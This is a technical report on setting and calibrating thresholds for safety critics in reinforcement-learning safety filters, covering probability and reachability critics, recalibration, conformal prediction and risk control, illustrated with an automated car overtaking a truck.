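# Calibrating the thresholds of safety critics when the data distribution shifts

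## What a safety critic predicts and what its threshold decides

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward, and over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A policy that collects a lot of reward can still be dangerous. One common approach is to leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and substitutes another when the proposal looks too risky. When the system is too complicated for exact analysis, the filter estimates risk with a safety critic, a function (usually a neural network) that researchers fit to examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. The critic outputs a number for each state and action, and the filter intervenes when that number crosses a threshold.

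Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how wrong the critic is, which is hard to know in advance.

### A car that has to overtake

Suppose an automated car is behind a slow truck on a two-lane road, with another car coming the other way. The automated car chooses an action ten times a second, and a collision counts as a violation. Its task policy learned to arrive early and pulls out to pass whenever that saves time. Its backup policy brakes and returns to its lane behind the truck. At every step, the filter uses the critic to score the task policy's proposed action and allows it if the score is acceptable. Otherwise, the car carries out the backup policy's action.

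*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) applies a filter of this kind to robots, with a "recovery policy" as the backup. Its critic scores the action as well as the state, so the filter can switch to the backup before the robot does something dangerous. Control theory used this kind of switching earlier. The controller in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) intervenes only when needed to maintain its computed safety guarantee, or when new observations lower confidence in that guarantee.

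A learned backup policy is not guaranteed to be safe, so a car can crash even when its filter is right to intervene. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) states explicitly that its backup policy is only the safest one available. In the overtaking example, braking helps while the car is still half behind the truck, but much less once the car is alongside and the traffic behind has closed the gap.

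### Critics that output a probability

The safety critic in its present form goes back to Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. There were forerunners, which they acknowledge: Geibel and Wysotzki had added a learned risk estimate to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Hans and colleagues had paired a "safety function" with a backup policy in 2008. The 2020 critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its policy. Write $I(s)=1$ if $s$ is a failure and $0$ otherwise. The critic $Q$ should then satisfy

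$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training nudges the network's output at each recorded step towards the right-hand side, which contains the network's own output one step later. News of a crash therefore travels backwards through the data, one step at a time.

Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy. Data from an untrained agent would have made even cautious actions look deadly, because reckless ones followed them. For the car, the critic therefore estimates the chance of a collision if the car pulls out now and the filter stays on. Their filter had no separate backup. It discarded every sampled action that scored above the threshold, and if none remained, it took the one with the lowest score.

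The discount makes it slightly misleading to call the critic's output a probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the output equals the true probability of a future violation when $\gamma=1$, but in practice they used discounts from 0.5 to 0.85. With a discount, a certain crash $k$ steps ahead scores only $\gamma^k$, so the threshold partly sets how early the filter catches a crash. In their Maze task, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so a certain crash three steps away scored 0.125 and passed the filter. Thresholds that seem to imply very different attitudes to risk can also give the same warning time. The threshold was 0.3 with a discount of 0.8 for a simulated navigation problem, and 0.05 with a discount of 0.55 for obstacle avoidance on a physical surgical robot. Both catch a certain crash from five steps ahead.

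### Critics that output a margin

The other family of critics comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, with $\ell(s)<0$ meaning failure. The reachability value of a state is the worst margin the system will ever see if it acts as safely as it can from then on:

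$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If a car's best evasive manoeuvre leaves it four metres from the oncoming vehicle at their closest point, the car's state has value 4. From a state with a negative value, the car will hit something whatever it does. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the matching one-step equation, $V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\max_a V(s')\}$, which holds because the smallest margin from now on is either the present one, $\ell(s)$, or a later one.

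Classical methods solve that equation on a grid, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Learning the solution from samples runs into a different obstacle. The equation is not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly does not pull every starting guess towards one answer. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, repaired this with a discount. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the repair over to standard learning algorithms and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The learning target for the critic $Q$ is now

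$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big\}.$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends now and only the present margin counts; otherwise, the worse of the present and future margins counts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same construction to cars.

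Under that reading, the discounted value is also biased. Stopping an episode early can only leave out margins that would have come later, so the discounted value is never lower than the true worst margin and is often higher. For example, suppose the overtaking car has pulled out too late to avoid a collision. The two cars close at five metres per step (both doing 90 km/h), and the margin is the distance between them less a one-metre buffer. Assume that both kinds of critic have learned their equations perfectly.

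| Steps before impact | Margin (m) | Probability critic, $\gamma=0.5$ | Reachability critic, $\gamma=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 0.03 | +0.46 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.125 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Without discounting, every entry in the probability column would be 1 and every entry in the reachability column would be −1. With discounting, the reachability critic's value is positive five steps before failure, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the task policy steer into that state from one where the car could still have escaped. The discount of 0.98 is realistic, since Huriot and colleagues train with it.

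High values have opposite meanings in the two columns, which causes confusion in the literature. In this report, a high score from a probability critic means danger, and the filter intervenes when the score rises above the threshold. For a reachability critic, a high value means safety, a negative margin means failure, and the filter intervenes when the value falls below the threshold. Some papers reverse the reachability convention. For example, *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) writes the same discounted equation with a maximum in place of the minimum, so high values mean danger. Changing the sign of both the margin and the value converts one convention to the other.

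The critics also differ in what they assume the car does after an action. The reachability value assumes that the car then drives as safely as possible. Pulling out early might carry a fair chance of a collision under the filtered policy and still have a reachability value well within the safe range, because hard braking would prevent the collision. But this value assumes an ideal driver, and the car has only a learned backup policy. Rao and colleagues distinguish the states from which a given policy stays safe from the larger set from which some policy could. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the learned value at a state may not equal the margin that the learned backup policy actually achieves from there. The mismatch is dangerous when the learned value is higher than that margin.

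### What a hand-picked threshold means

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a policy filtered at a threshold of $\varepsilon$ has a discounted failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that the critic gives the true probability for every state and action the agent has experienced, the training data cover whatever the agent encounters later, and a safe action always exists. They say they make these assumptions for the analysis "but *not* in our experiments".

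In the experiments, raising the threshold lets the agent take riskier routes. One task is a simulated walk to a goal, with a narrow bridge between two lava pits on the direct route. At a threshold of 0.05 the agent goes the long way round, and at 0.2 it crosses between the pits. This is decent evidence that the critic ranks the routes correctly, but not that the agent would fall in at most 5% or 20% of attempts, since a critic whose probabilities were all three times too low could produce the same two routes. More generally, applying the same strictly increasing function to the critic's output and the threshold leaves the filter's decisions unchanged. Interpreting the threshold as a limit on the failure rate therefore requires comparing the critic's predictions with actual outcomes.

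People mostly choose thresholds by trying several. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each task to get the best ratio of successes to violations, and chose values from 0.05 to 0.35. Huriot and colleagues chose 0.1 for a simulated driving task because it gave the best balance of safety and progress. The learned values in that task ranged from −7.5 to 27.5, so I doubt anyone could infer an accident rate from the threshold.

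A tuned threshold is also reliable only under the conditions it was tuned for. In the same driving task, the filter with its threshold fixed at 0.1 let the learned value drop below 0.1 for an average of 1.2 steps per run, out of about 604. When Huriot and colleagues kept the same filter but added random disturbances to the steering, the average rose to 4.8 steps. It was 3.8 when they disturbed the speed and 3.4 when they disturbed both. These counts are small, come from 16 runs per condition, and measure low learned values rather than collisions.

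### Misses and false alarms

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a step where it lets the task policy act and a violation follows that an intervention could have prevented. A false alarm is a step where it overrides an action that would have done no harm. For the overtaking car, a miss can mean a head-on collision, while a false alarm means a few more seconds behind the truck. For a fixed critic, a stricter threshold generally reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so the sensible threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

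False alarms interrupt the task, which is a reason not to make the threshold as strict as possible. In a second task from Huriot and colleagues, where a simulated car drives to a series of goals among obstacles, the unfiltered task policy reached 5.92 goals per run. Under a fixed-threshold filter it reached 1.16, with the backup policy in control for 435 of 1,000 steps. The car still spent 140 steps per run with its learned value below the safe limit (down from 287), so the filter fell far short of complete safety. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the 435 interventions were unnecessary. False alarms are hard to count in general because once the backup takes over, nobody sees what the task policy's action would have led to, unless a simulator can replay the moment.

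A task policy that doesn't account for the filter keeps pushing toward the boundary. Rao and colleagues point out that switching between the task and backup policies then becomes erratic and jittery, which is particularly unwelcome with a human on board. Each false alarm also puts the car under the control of a backup policy that might itself do something dangerous, such as braking hard in the oncoming lane.

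*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) reports that building caution into a critic by biasing its predicted costs upwards tends to flatten the differences between safe and unsafe actions. On one driving task, the bias more than tripled the error in the slope of the predicted hazard map, from 0.58 to 1.95. The paper studied critics that predict accumulated cost and shape the policy's training, so its evidence bears only indirectly on switching filters. The upward bias is the usual remedy when critics learn poorly from sparse or noisy cost signals, and sparse signals are normal for safety critics. In one of the manipulation tasks in *Recovery RL*, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions used for pretraining contained a violation.

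Some violations are not caused by a badly set threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the backup policy was already in control when violations occurred. In a task where a robot pulls a block out from among others, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had raised the alarm but the backup had failed. In the obstacle-avoidance task on the physical robot, the figure was zero, so the task policy was still in control at every violation. This split somewhat understates the critic's share of the failures, because an alarm that comes too late counts as a failure of the backup. A better threshold could plausibly have helped in the obstacle-avoidance task, but in the block task it could at most have started the backup earlier.

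### Calibration data and two kinds of shift

We can give a threshold a statistical meaning by comparing the critic's predictions with known outcomes. The cases used for this form a *calibration set*, which is held out from the critic's training and used only to set the threshold, typically by taking a quantile of the critic's errors. The comparison is informative about the next drive only if that drive resembles the earlier ones. This condition is usually formalized as *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint distribution. Separate drives on the same roads with the same software are approximately exchangeable, but successive moments of one drive are not, because each state depends on the one before it.

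*Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur, while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. For example, the car moves to a region with more trucks and meets familiar overtaking situations more often. *Concept shift* is a change in the outcomes for the same input, as when the road is icy and a gap that used to be wide enough no longer is. Huriot and colleagues don't use these labels, but their disturbed steering is a fair example of concept shift. Their task with a series of goals is closer to covariate shift, because they trained the critic on trajectories from the unfiltered policy and then deployed it under a filtered one that visits different states.

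The type of shift can depend on what the critic predicts. Suppose a software update gives the car a bolder task policy but keeps the same backup. If the critic predicts the margin that the backup achieves from a given state, the update changes only which states come up, which is covariate shift. If the critic predicts whether the filtered car eventually crashes, the update also changes what happens after the same state and action, so it is concept shift as well.

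## Calibrated probabilities, coverage and risk control are different guarantees

Developers can use a calibration set to support claims that the critic's probabilities match observed frequencies, that an error bound holds in most cases, or that the filter rarely lets through an action that ends in a crash. Papers use "calibrated" loosely for all of these, but a critic can satisfy one and fail the others.

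### When a score of 10% means 10%

A critic is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ ends in a violation. Writing $f(X)$ for the critic's output and $Y=1$ for a violation, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p]=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ the critic outputs.}$$

A discounted critic fails this by construction, because it scores even a certain future crash below 1.

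The usual check is to group cases by score and compare each group's average score with how often the predicted event occurred. Suppose the developers of the overtaking car switch off the filter in a simulator, let the car carry out 1,000 proposed manoeuvres, and record how each one ends.

| Critic's score | Cases | Mean score | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 700 | 0.01 | 21 | 3% |
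| 0.05 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.10 | 60 | 30% |
| Above 0.2 | 100 | 0.30 | 90 | 90% |

This critic ranks the groups correctly, but each probability it predicts is only a third of the observed crash rate. A developer who would tolerate a 20% chance of a collision might set the threshold at 0.2, and the filter would pass the middle group, where 30% crashed. The expected calibration error, the most common summary of the gaps between predicted and observed rates, averages them in proportion to group size. Here it is $0.7\times0.02+0.2\times0.20+0.1\times0.60=0.114$.

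A critic that instead output 0.171, the overall crash rate, for every manoeuvre would be perfectly calibrated. It would be useless as a filter, though, because any threshold below 0.171 would block every manoeuvre and any threshold above it would block none.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, penalizes both faults. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard decomposition of it:

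$$\mathbb{E}[(F-Y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(F-\eta)^2]+\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)],$$

where $F$ is the critic's output and $\eta$ is the true violation rate among cases with that output. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when the critic sorts cases into groups that nearly all crash or nearly all don't. The constant critic scores $0+0.1418$. If we give every case its group's mean score, the critic in the table scores $0.0443+0.0714=0.1157$, so it is the better forecaster despite being badly calibrated. Its fault is also easier to fix. Relabelling the three groups 0.03, 0.30 and 0.90 removes the first term, whereas no relabelling can make the constant critic tell one manoeuvre from another.

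A filter's decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so it doesn't need calibration at every exact score. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that suits this case, the Cutoff Calibration Error, which is the largest value of $\big|\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}]\big|$ over all intervals $I$ of scores. An order-preserving relabelling of the scores can reduce the expected loss from threshold decisions by at most twice this error. The error can also be estimated reliably from data, which is not true in general of the expected calibration error when scores are continuous. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) offers a measure that also covers relabellings that change the order of the scores, though a filter would have little reason to stop middling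 scores and pass high ones.

### What recalibration can guarantee

Relabelling the groups in the table is a simple form of recalibration, in which a developer uses held-out cases to map the critic's scores to better ones. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, ask which maps work without assumptions about how the data arise. They call a predictor $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-calibrated if its output is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They also ask whether a method can drive $\varepsilon$ to zero for every critic and every distribution as calibration data accumulate.

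The most popular calibration methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number. Both are injective, meaning that different scores stay different. Gupta and colleagues prove that no injective method can achieve distribution-free calibration, even with unlimited data.

The reason is that a neural network with continuous outputs practically never gives two cases the same score. An injective map keeps these scores distinct, so calibration has to hold separately at each score, and the calibration set holds at most one outcome for each. One outcome isn't enough to tell a score at which half of all manoeuvres crash from a pair of neighbouring scores where one always crashes and the other never does. An error bound that is valid in both situations has to be wide. By their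 argument, the $\varepsilon$ that an injective method can guarantee is at least $(0.5-\alpha)/2$, which is 20 percentage points when $\alpha=0.1$.

Binning escapes because it throws information away. All cases in a bin get the same output, so their outcomes can be averaged. With $B$ bins fixed in advance, and $N_b$ cases in bin $b$ whose outcomes have variance $\hat V_b$, the observed rate in every bin is simultaneously within

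$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

of the true one, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For the table above, at $\alpha=0.1$, this gives 3% plus or minus 3.9 points in the lowest bin, 30% plus or minus 16.5 in the middle, and 90% plus or minus 22.5 at the top. Those are wide margins for 1,000 simulated manoeuvres. Ten times as much data would narrow the lowest bin's margin to about 0.8 points.

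Scores from a safety critic tend to pile up near zero, so if the bins have equal width, the upper ones can be almost empty. Gupta and colleagues recommend bins with roughly equal numbers of cases, and set aside part of the calibration data to find the boundaries. But when violations are rare, a safety filter that uses these bins may group the few really dangerous cases with many milder ones in the top bin.

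Platt scaling may still work well in practice. If the true relationship between score and probability is roughly S-shaped, it may well beat binning on a small data set. But it assumes that shape, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where it fails even their weaker interval-based criterion, however much data it is fitted on. They prove a finite-sample bound for isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function and so merges neighbouring scores where the observed rates would otherwise decrease. Platt and temperature scaling also preserve the order of the scores, so they can't give the filter a better combination of misses and false alarms than it could already get by moving its threshold.

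### Calibrating a forecast that changes at every step

A critic makes a forecast at every step of a manoeuvre, but the outcome is known only at the end. The examples so far simplified this to one forecast and one outcome per manoeuvre. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues study the case of repeated forecasts for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The forecasts are of success rather than violation, but the statistical problem is the same.

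The sequential Brier score compares the forecast at each time step with the eventual outcome. The best possible forecast under this score is the policy's value function, meaning the expected final result given everything seen so far. This suggests training the forecaster the way reinforcement learning trains value functions. Earlier detectors compared the forecast at every step with the final outcome, whereas the new method, temporal-difference calibration, trains each forecast towards the next one and only the last towards the outcome.

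The experiments covered four models, a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks (LIBERO), and recordings from two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. The WidowX data had 532 attempts at eight tasks, and the Franka data had 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Each result is an average over 21 random splits of the tasks into training and held-back sets. The table compares two versions of SAFE, a detector that uses the model's internal features, on the held-back tasks. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a successful one.

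| Model and setting | Brier, outcome training | Brier, temporal-difference | AUC, outcome training | AUC, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65.0 | 82.9 |

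The Brier score improved in five of the six settings. Half of the Franka attempts succeeded, so a forecaster that always answered 50% would score 0.25 there. The original detector did worse than that and the new one did better. A variant that used only the models' output probabilities also improved the score in all five settings where the researchers could test it, most of all on WidowX (from 0.344 to 0.192).

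Across all the methods tested, lower Brier scores tended to go with higher AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank failures against successes (the rank correlation was −0.69). But in two settings the Brier score improved substantially while AUC fell by about four points, so anyone who wants a filter should check the ranking separately. The forecasts also transferred poorly to the WidowX arm. A predictor trained on the simulated tasks and applied directly to the arm had an AUC of 53.7, barely better than chance, and a Brier score of 0.413.

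### Coverage and risk control

A method that outputs a set or interval, rather than a probability, has *coverage* $1-\alpha$ if that set or interval contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage suits reachability critics. If the critic predicts that a car will stay six metres clear, a conformal method might output "at least 3.5 metres" and be right 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the critic is inaccurate, though the bound is then looser.

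Coverage is much less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. If 2% of proposals lead to a crash, a method that always answers "no crash" has 98% coverage but misses every crash. Gupta and colleagues note that when the probability of a crash is 50%, a method with 90% coverage has to include both "crash" and "no crash" in its answer in at least 80% of cases, even if the developers know the probability exactly.

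A coverage guarantee can also be limited to certain cases. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues add a rule that stops the robot when its predicted chance of failure crosses a conformal threshold, set using only successful attempts. They guarantee that a new successful attempt will run to the end without an alarm with probability $1-\alpha$. This limits false alarms but not the share of failures the rule misses.

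*Risk control* lets the developer choose what to limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more cautious as it increases. For a probability critic we can let the filter pass an action only if its score is below $1-\lambda$. Each case $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, for example 1 if the filter passes an action that leads to a crash and 0 otherwise. The method picks

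$$\hat\lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha\Big\},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The theorem says that $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$ for the next case, provided that the $n+1$ loss functions are exchangeable, never increase with $\lambda$, are continuous from the right, and are at most $\alpha$ at the most cautious setting. Split conformal prediction, the standard way to get coverage, is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the outcome.

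The proof uses $\lambda'$, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases would be at most $\alpha$ if the new case were already in the data. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. Because the new case's loss is unknown, the actual rule uses the largest possible value, which makes $\hat\lambda$ at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. The loss never increases with caution, so the expected loss at $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$.

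With the 1,000 simulated manoeuvres and $\alpha=0.05$, the rule allows at most 49 passed crashes, since $50/1001$ is just under 5%. Blocking only the top group would leave 81 passed crashes and blocking the top two would leave 21, so the threshold falls within the middle group.

This limit on crashes per proposal can be weak. If only 2% of proposals are unsafe, a filter that passes everything meets it. To limit the miss rate (the share of unsafe proposals that get through), the developers have to calibrate on unsafe cases alone. They need at least 19 unsafe cases for a 5% limit, because with fewer, the term $B/(n+1)$ exceeds 5% by itself and the rule blocks everything.

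Monotonicity is the condition that filters are most likely to violate. It holds for misses on a fixed log of proposals, because a more cautious filter can only turn missed crashes into interventions. It may not hold for crashes of the running car, because a more cautious filter switches more often to a backup policy that can also crash. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for a non-monotone loss the rule can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with a stability condition. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with settings that change the policy itself.

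*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already offered a method that doesn't need monotonicity. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds $\alpha$. The developer can start with the most cautious threshold, move towards looser ones, and stop at the first that fails. With independent calibration cases, the probability that any accepted threshold has a risk above $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$, which the developer also chooses. The method can limit several risks at once, such as misses and false alarms. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

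This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the expected loss, so it requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 cases, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the paper's standard test accepts a threshold only if it passes at most 37 crashes, compared with 49 under conformal risk control.

### What the guarantee averages over

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss averaged over both new cases and possible calibration sets. A developer has only one calibration set, and if it is an unlucky one, the expected loss on new cases can exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded 10%, though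 some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the cases are independent and have no ties, it follows an exact Beta distribution, a result that *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) traces back to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution.

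Suppose the developers calibrate a filter to a 5% miss rate on 99 unsafe cases. The rule allows four misses. Across calibration sets, the filter's true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution with a mean of exactly 5%. About 44% of calibration sets produce a filter that misses more than 5% of unsafe proposals, and about 2.5% produce one that misses more than 10%. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, argue for using the whole distribution of plausible losses given the observed calibration set, and show that conformal risk control uses only its mean. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the developers could allow only one miss among the 99 cases.

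Most people want a guarantee for the car's current situation, which is much harder to get. If a tenth of the unsafe proposals occur in fog, an overall miss rate of 5% can mean 1% in clear weather and 41% in fog. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reports that when inputs are continuous, any method that guarantees coverage at each input for every distribution must output intervals of infinite expected length. The same obstacle affects crash probabilities. According to *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020), a distribution-free interval for the probability at a given input can't shrink to zero width as data accumulate.

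Developers can still get guarantees for groups they define beforehand, such as fog and clear weather, by calibrating each group separately. Each group then needs its own data, and dangerous conditions usually have the fewest recorded cases.

### The same filter with a bolder policy

Even a correct miss rate doesn't tell us how dangerous the passed actions are. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of unsafe proposals and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. If a share $\pi$ of the task policy's proposals is unsafe, the unsafe share of the actions that get through is

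$$\frac{0.05\,\pi}{0.05\,\pi+0.80\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Unsafe proposals | Unsafe actions passed, per 1,000 proposals | Safe actions passed, per 1,000 proposals | Unsafe share of passed actions | Unsafe share of blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 784 | 0.13% | 9% |
| 30% | 15 | 560 | 2.6% | 67% |

Both rows have the same critic, threshold and two error rates. Only the task policy has changed, and a passed action is now about 20 times as likely to be unsafe. With the careful policy, more than nine out of ten interventions are false alarms, so a developer who looked only at interventions might well be tempted to loosen the threshold.

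The critic's probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it was calibrated when 2% of proposals were unsafe. If that share rises to 30% while the score distributions for safe and unsafe proposals each stay the same, the odds of a crash at every score rise 21-fold, so a score of 10% now corresponds to a crash rate of 70%. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a critic whose probability is right for each state and action stays calibrated, but its miss and false-alarm rates will generally change from 5% and 20%.

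## Setting the threshold from held-out data

Split conformal prediction is named for the split between the critic's training data and the calibration set. The resulting threshold's guarantee depends on which cases developers calibrate on and how they score errors.

### From errors to a threshold

Suppose the developers of the overtaking car have a reachability critic and want to know how far they can trust its predicted margins. They simulate 19 manoeuvres in which the backup policy takes over after the critic's prediction, and record the smallest margin each time. For manoeuvre $i$, let $\hat V_i$ be the predicted margin and $V_i$ the achieved one. Tabbara and colleagues, who apply the method to a simulated highway, use the nonconformity score

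$$S_i=\max(0,\ \hat V_i-V_i).$$

The score is one-sided. An overestimate counts in full, while an underestimate scores zero because extra clearance does no harm.

In eight of the 19 manoeuvres, the car kept at least the predicted margin. In the other 11, the critic overestimated the margin by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.2 metres.

To get coverage $1-\alpha$ from $n$ scores, the developers sort them and take the one with rank

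$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

This score is called $\hat q$. For 90% coverage, $k=20\times0.9=18$, and the 18th smallest score is 2.5 metres. If the critic predicts a margin of 8 metres for a new manoeuvre, the developers can claim a margin of at least 5.5 metres. After calibration, the filter intervenes when the predicted margin falls below 2.5 metres rather than zero.

The theorem behind this says that if the $n$ calibration scores and the new score $S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, then

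$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1}\le \hat q)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new score is at most $\hat q$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the probability is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ by the choice of $k$. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it is also less than $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the bound isn't much more conservative than necessary.

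The developers have to fix the critic and the score before looking at the calibration cases, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. If they also trained the critic on the 19 calibration manoeuvres, its errors on those would probably be smaller than on a new manoeuvre, and $\hat q$ would be too small.

The choice of score also affects the threshold. If the developers had used the absolute error, underestimates would have counted as well. Suppose the largest underestimate was 3.1 metres. The 18th smallest absolute error would then be 3.1 metres, and the filter would intervene earlier because of one overly pessimistic estimate.

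Huriot and colleagues also use a one-sided score, but compare the critic's output with its one-step learning target instead of the margin the car eventually achieves. That target is available at the next time step, which suits a filter that updates as it runs. However, the target includes the critic's own next prediction, so a critic that is equally optimistic at successive steps can score close to zero while the car is heading for a crash.

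### The smallest calibration set, and an unlucky one

The rank $k$ can't exceed $n$, because there are only $n$ scores to choose from. Rearranging $(n+1)(1-\alpha)\le n$ gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

Calibration needs at least 9 held-out cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With 19 manoeuvres, 95% coverage requires the largest score, 4.2 metres, so one bad prediction sets the threshold. For 99% coverage, the formula selects the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19, so the only valid correction is infinite and the filter has to block everything. Huriot and colleagues handle this case with a quantile function that returns infinity when there are too few scores for the requested level.

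Even with enough cases, the coverage for any one calibration set can fall short of the target, because it follows the Beta distribution mentioned earlier. To see why, assume that the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution function $F$. The coverage is $F(\hat q)$, the share of future cases with scores up to $\hat q$. Each $F(S_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers. It is at most $x$ exactly when at least $k$ of those numbers are at most $x$, which gives

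$$\mathbb{P}\big(F(\hat q)\le x\big)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}x^j(1-x)^{n-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$ variable, with mean $k/(n+1)$.

For the 19 manoeuvres, the coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. About 42% of calibration sets of this size give less than the intended 90% coverage, and about 8% give less than 80%. The standard deviation of the coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 cases, 2.1 with 199 and 0.7 with 1,999.

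### Crashes that the overestimation bound allows

A bound on the critic's error isn't yet a bound on crashes. The filter passes a manoeuvre only if $\hat V-\hat q$ is positive. If the achieved margin is at least $\hat V-\hat q$, the car stays clear, so an unsafe manoeuvre can get through only when the bound fails. It follows that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{passed and unsafe})\le\alpha.$$

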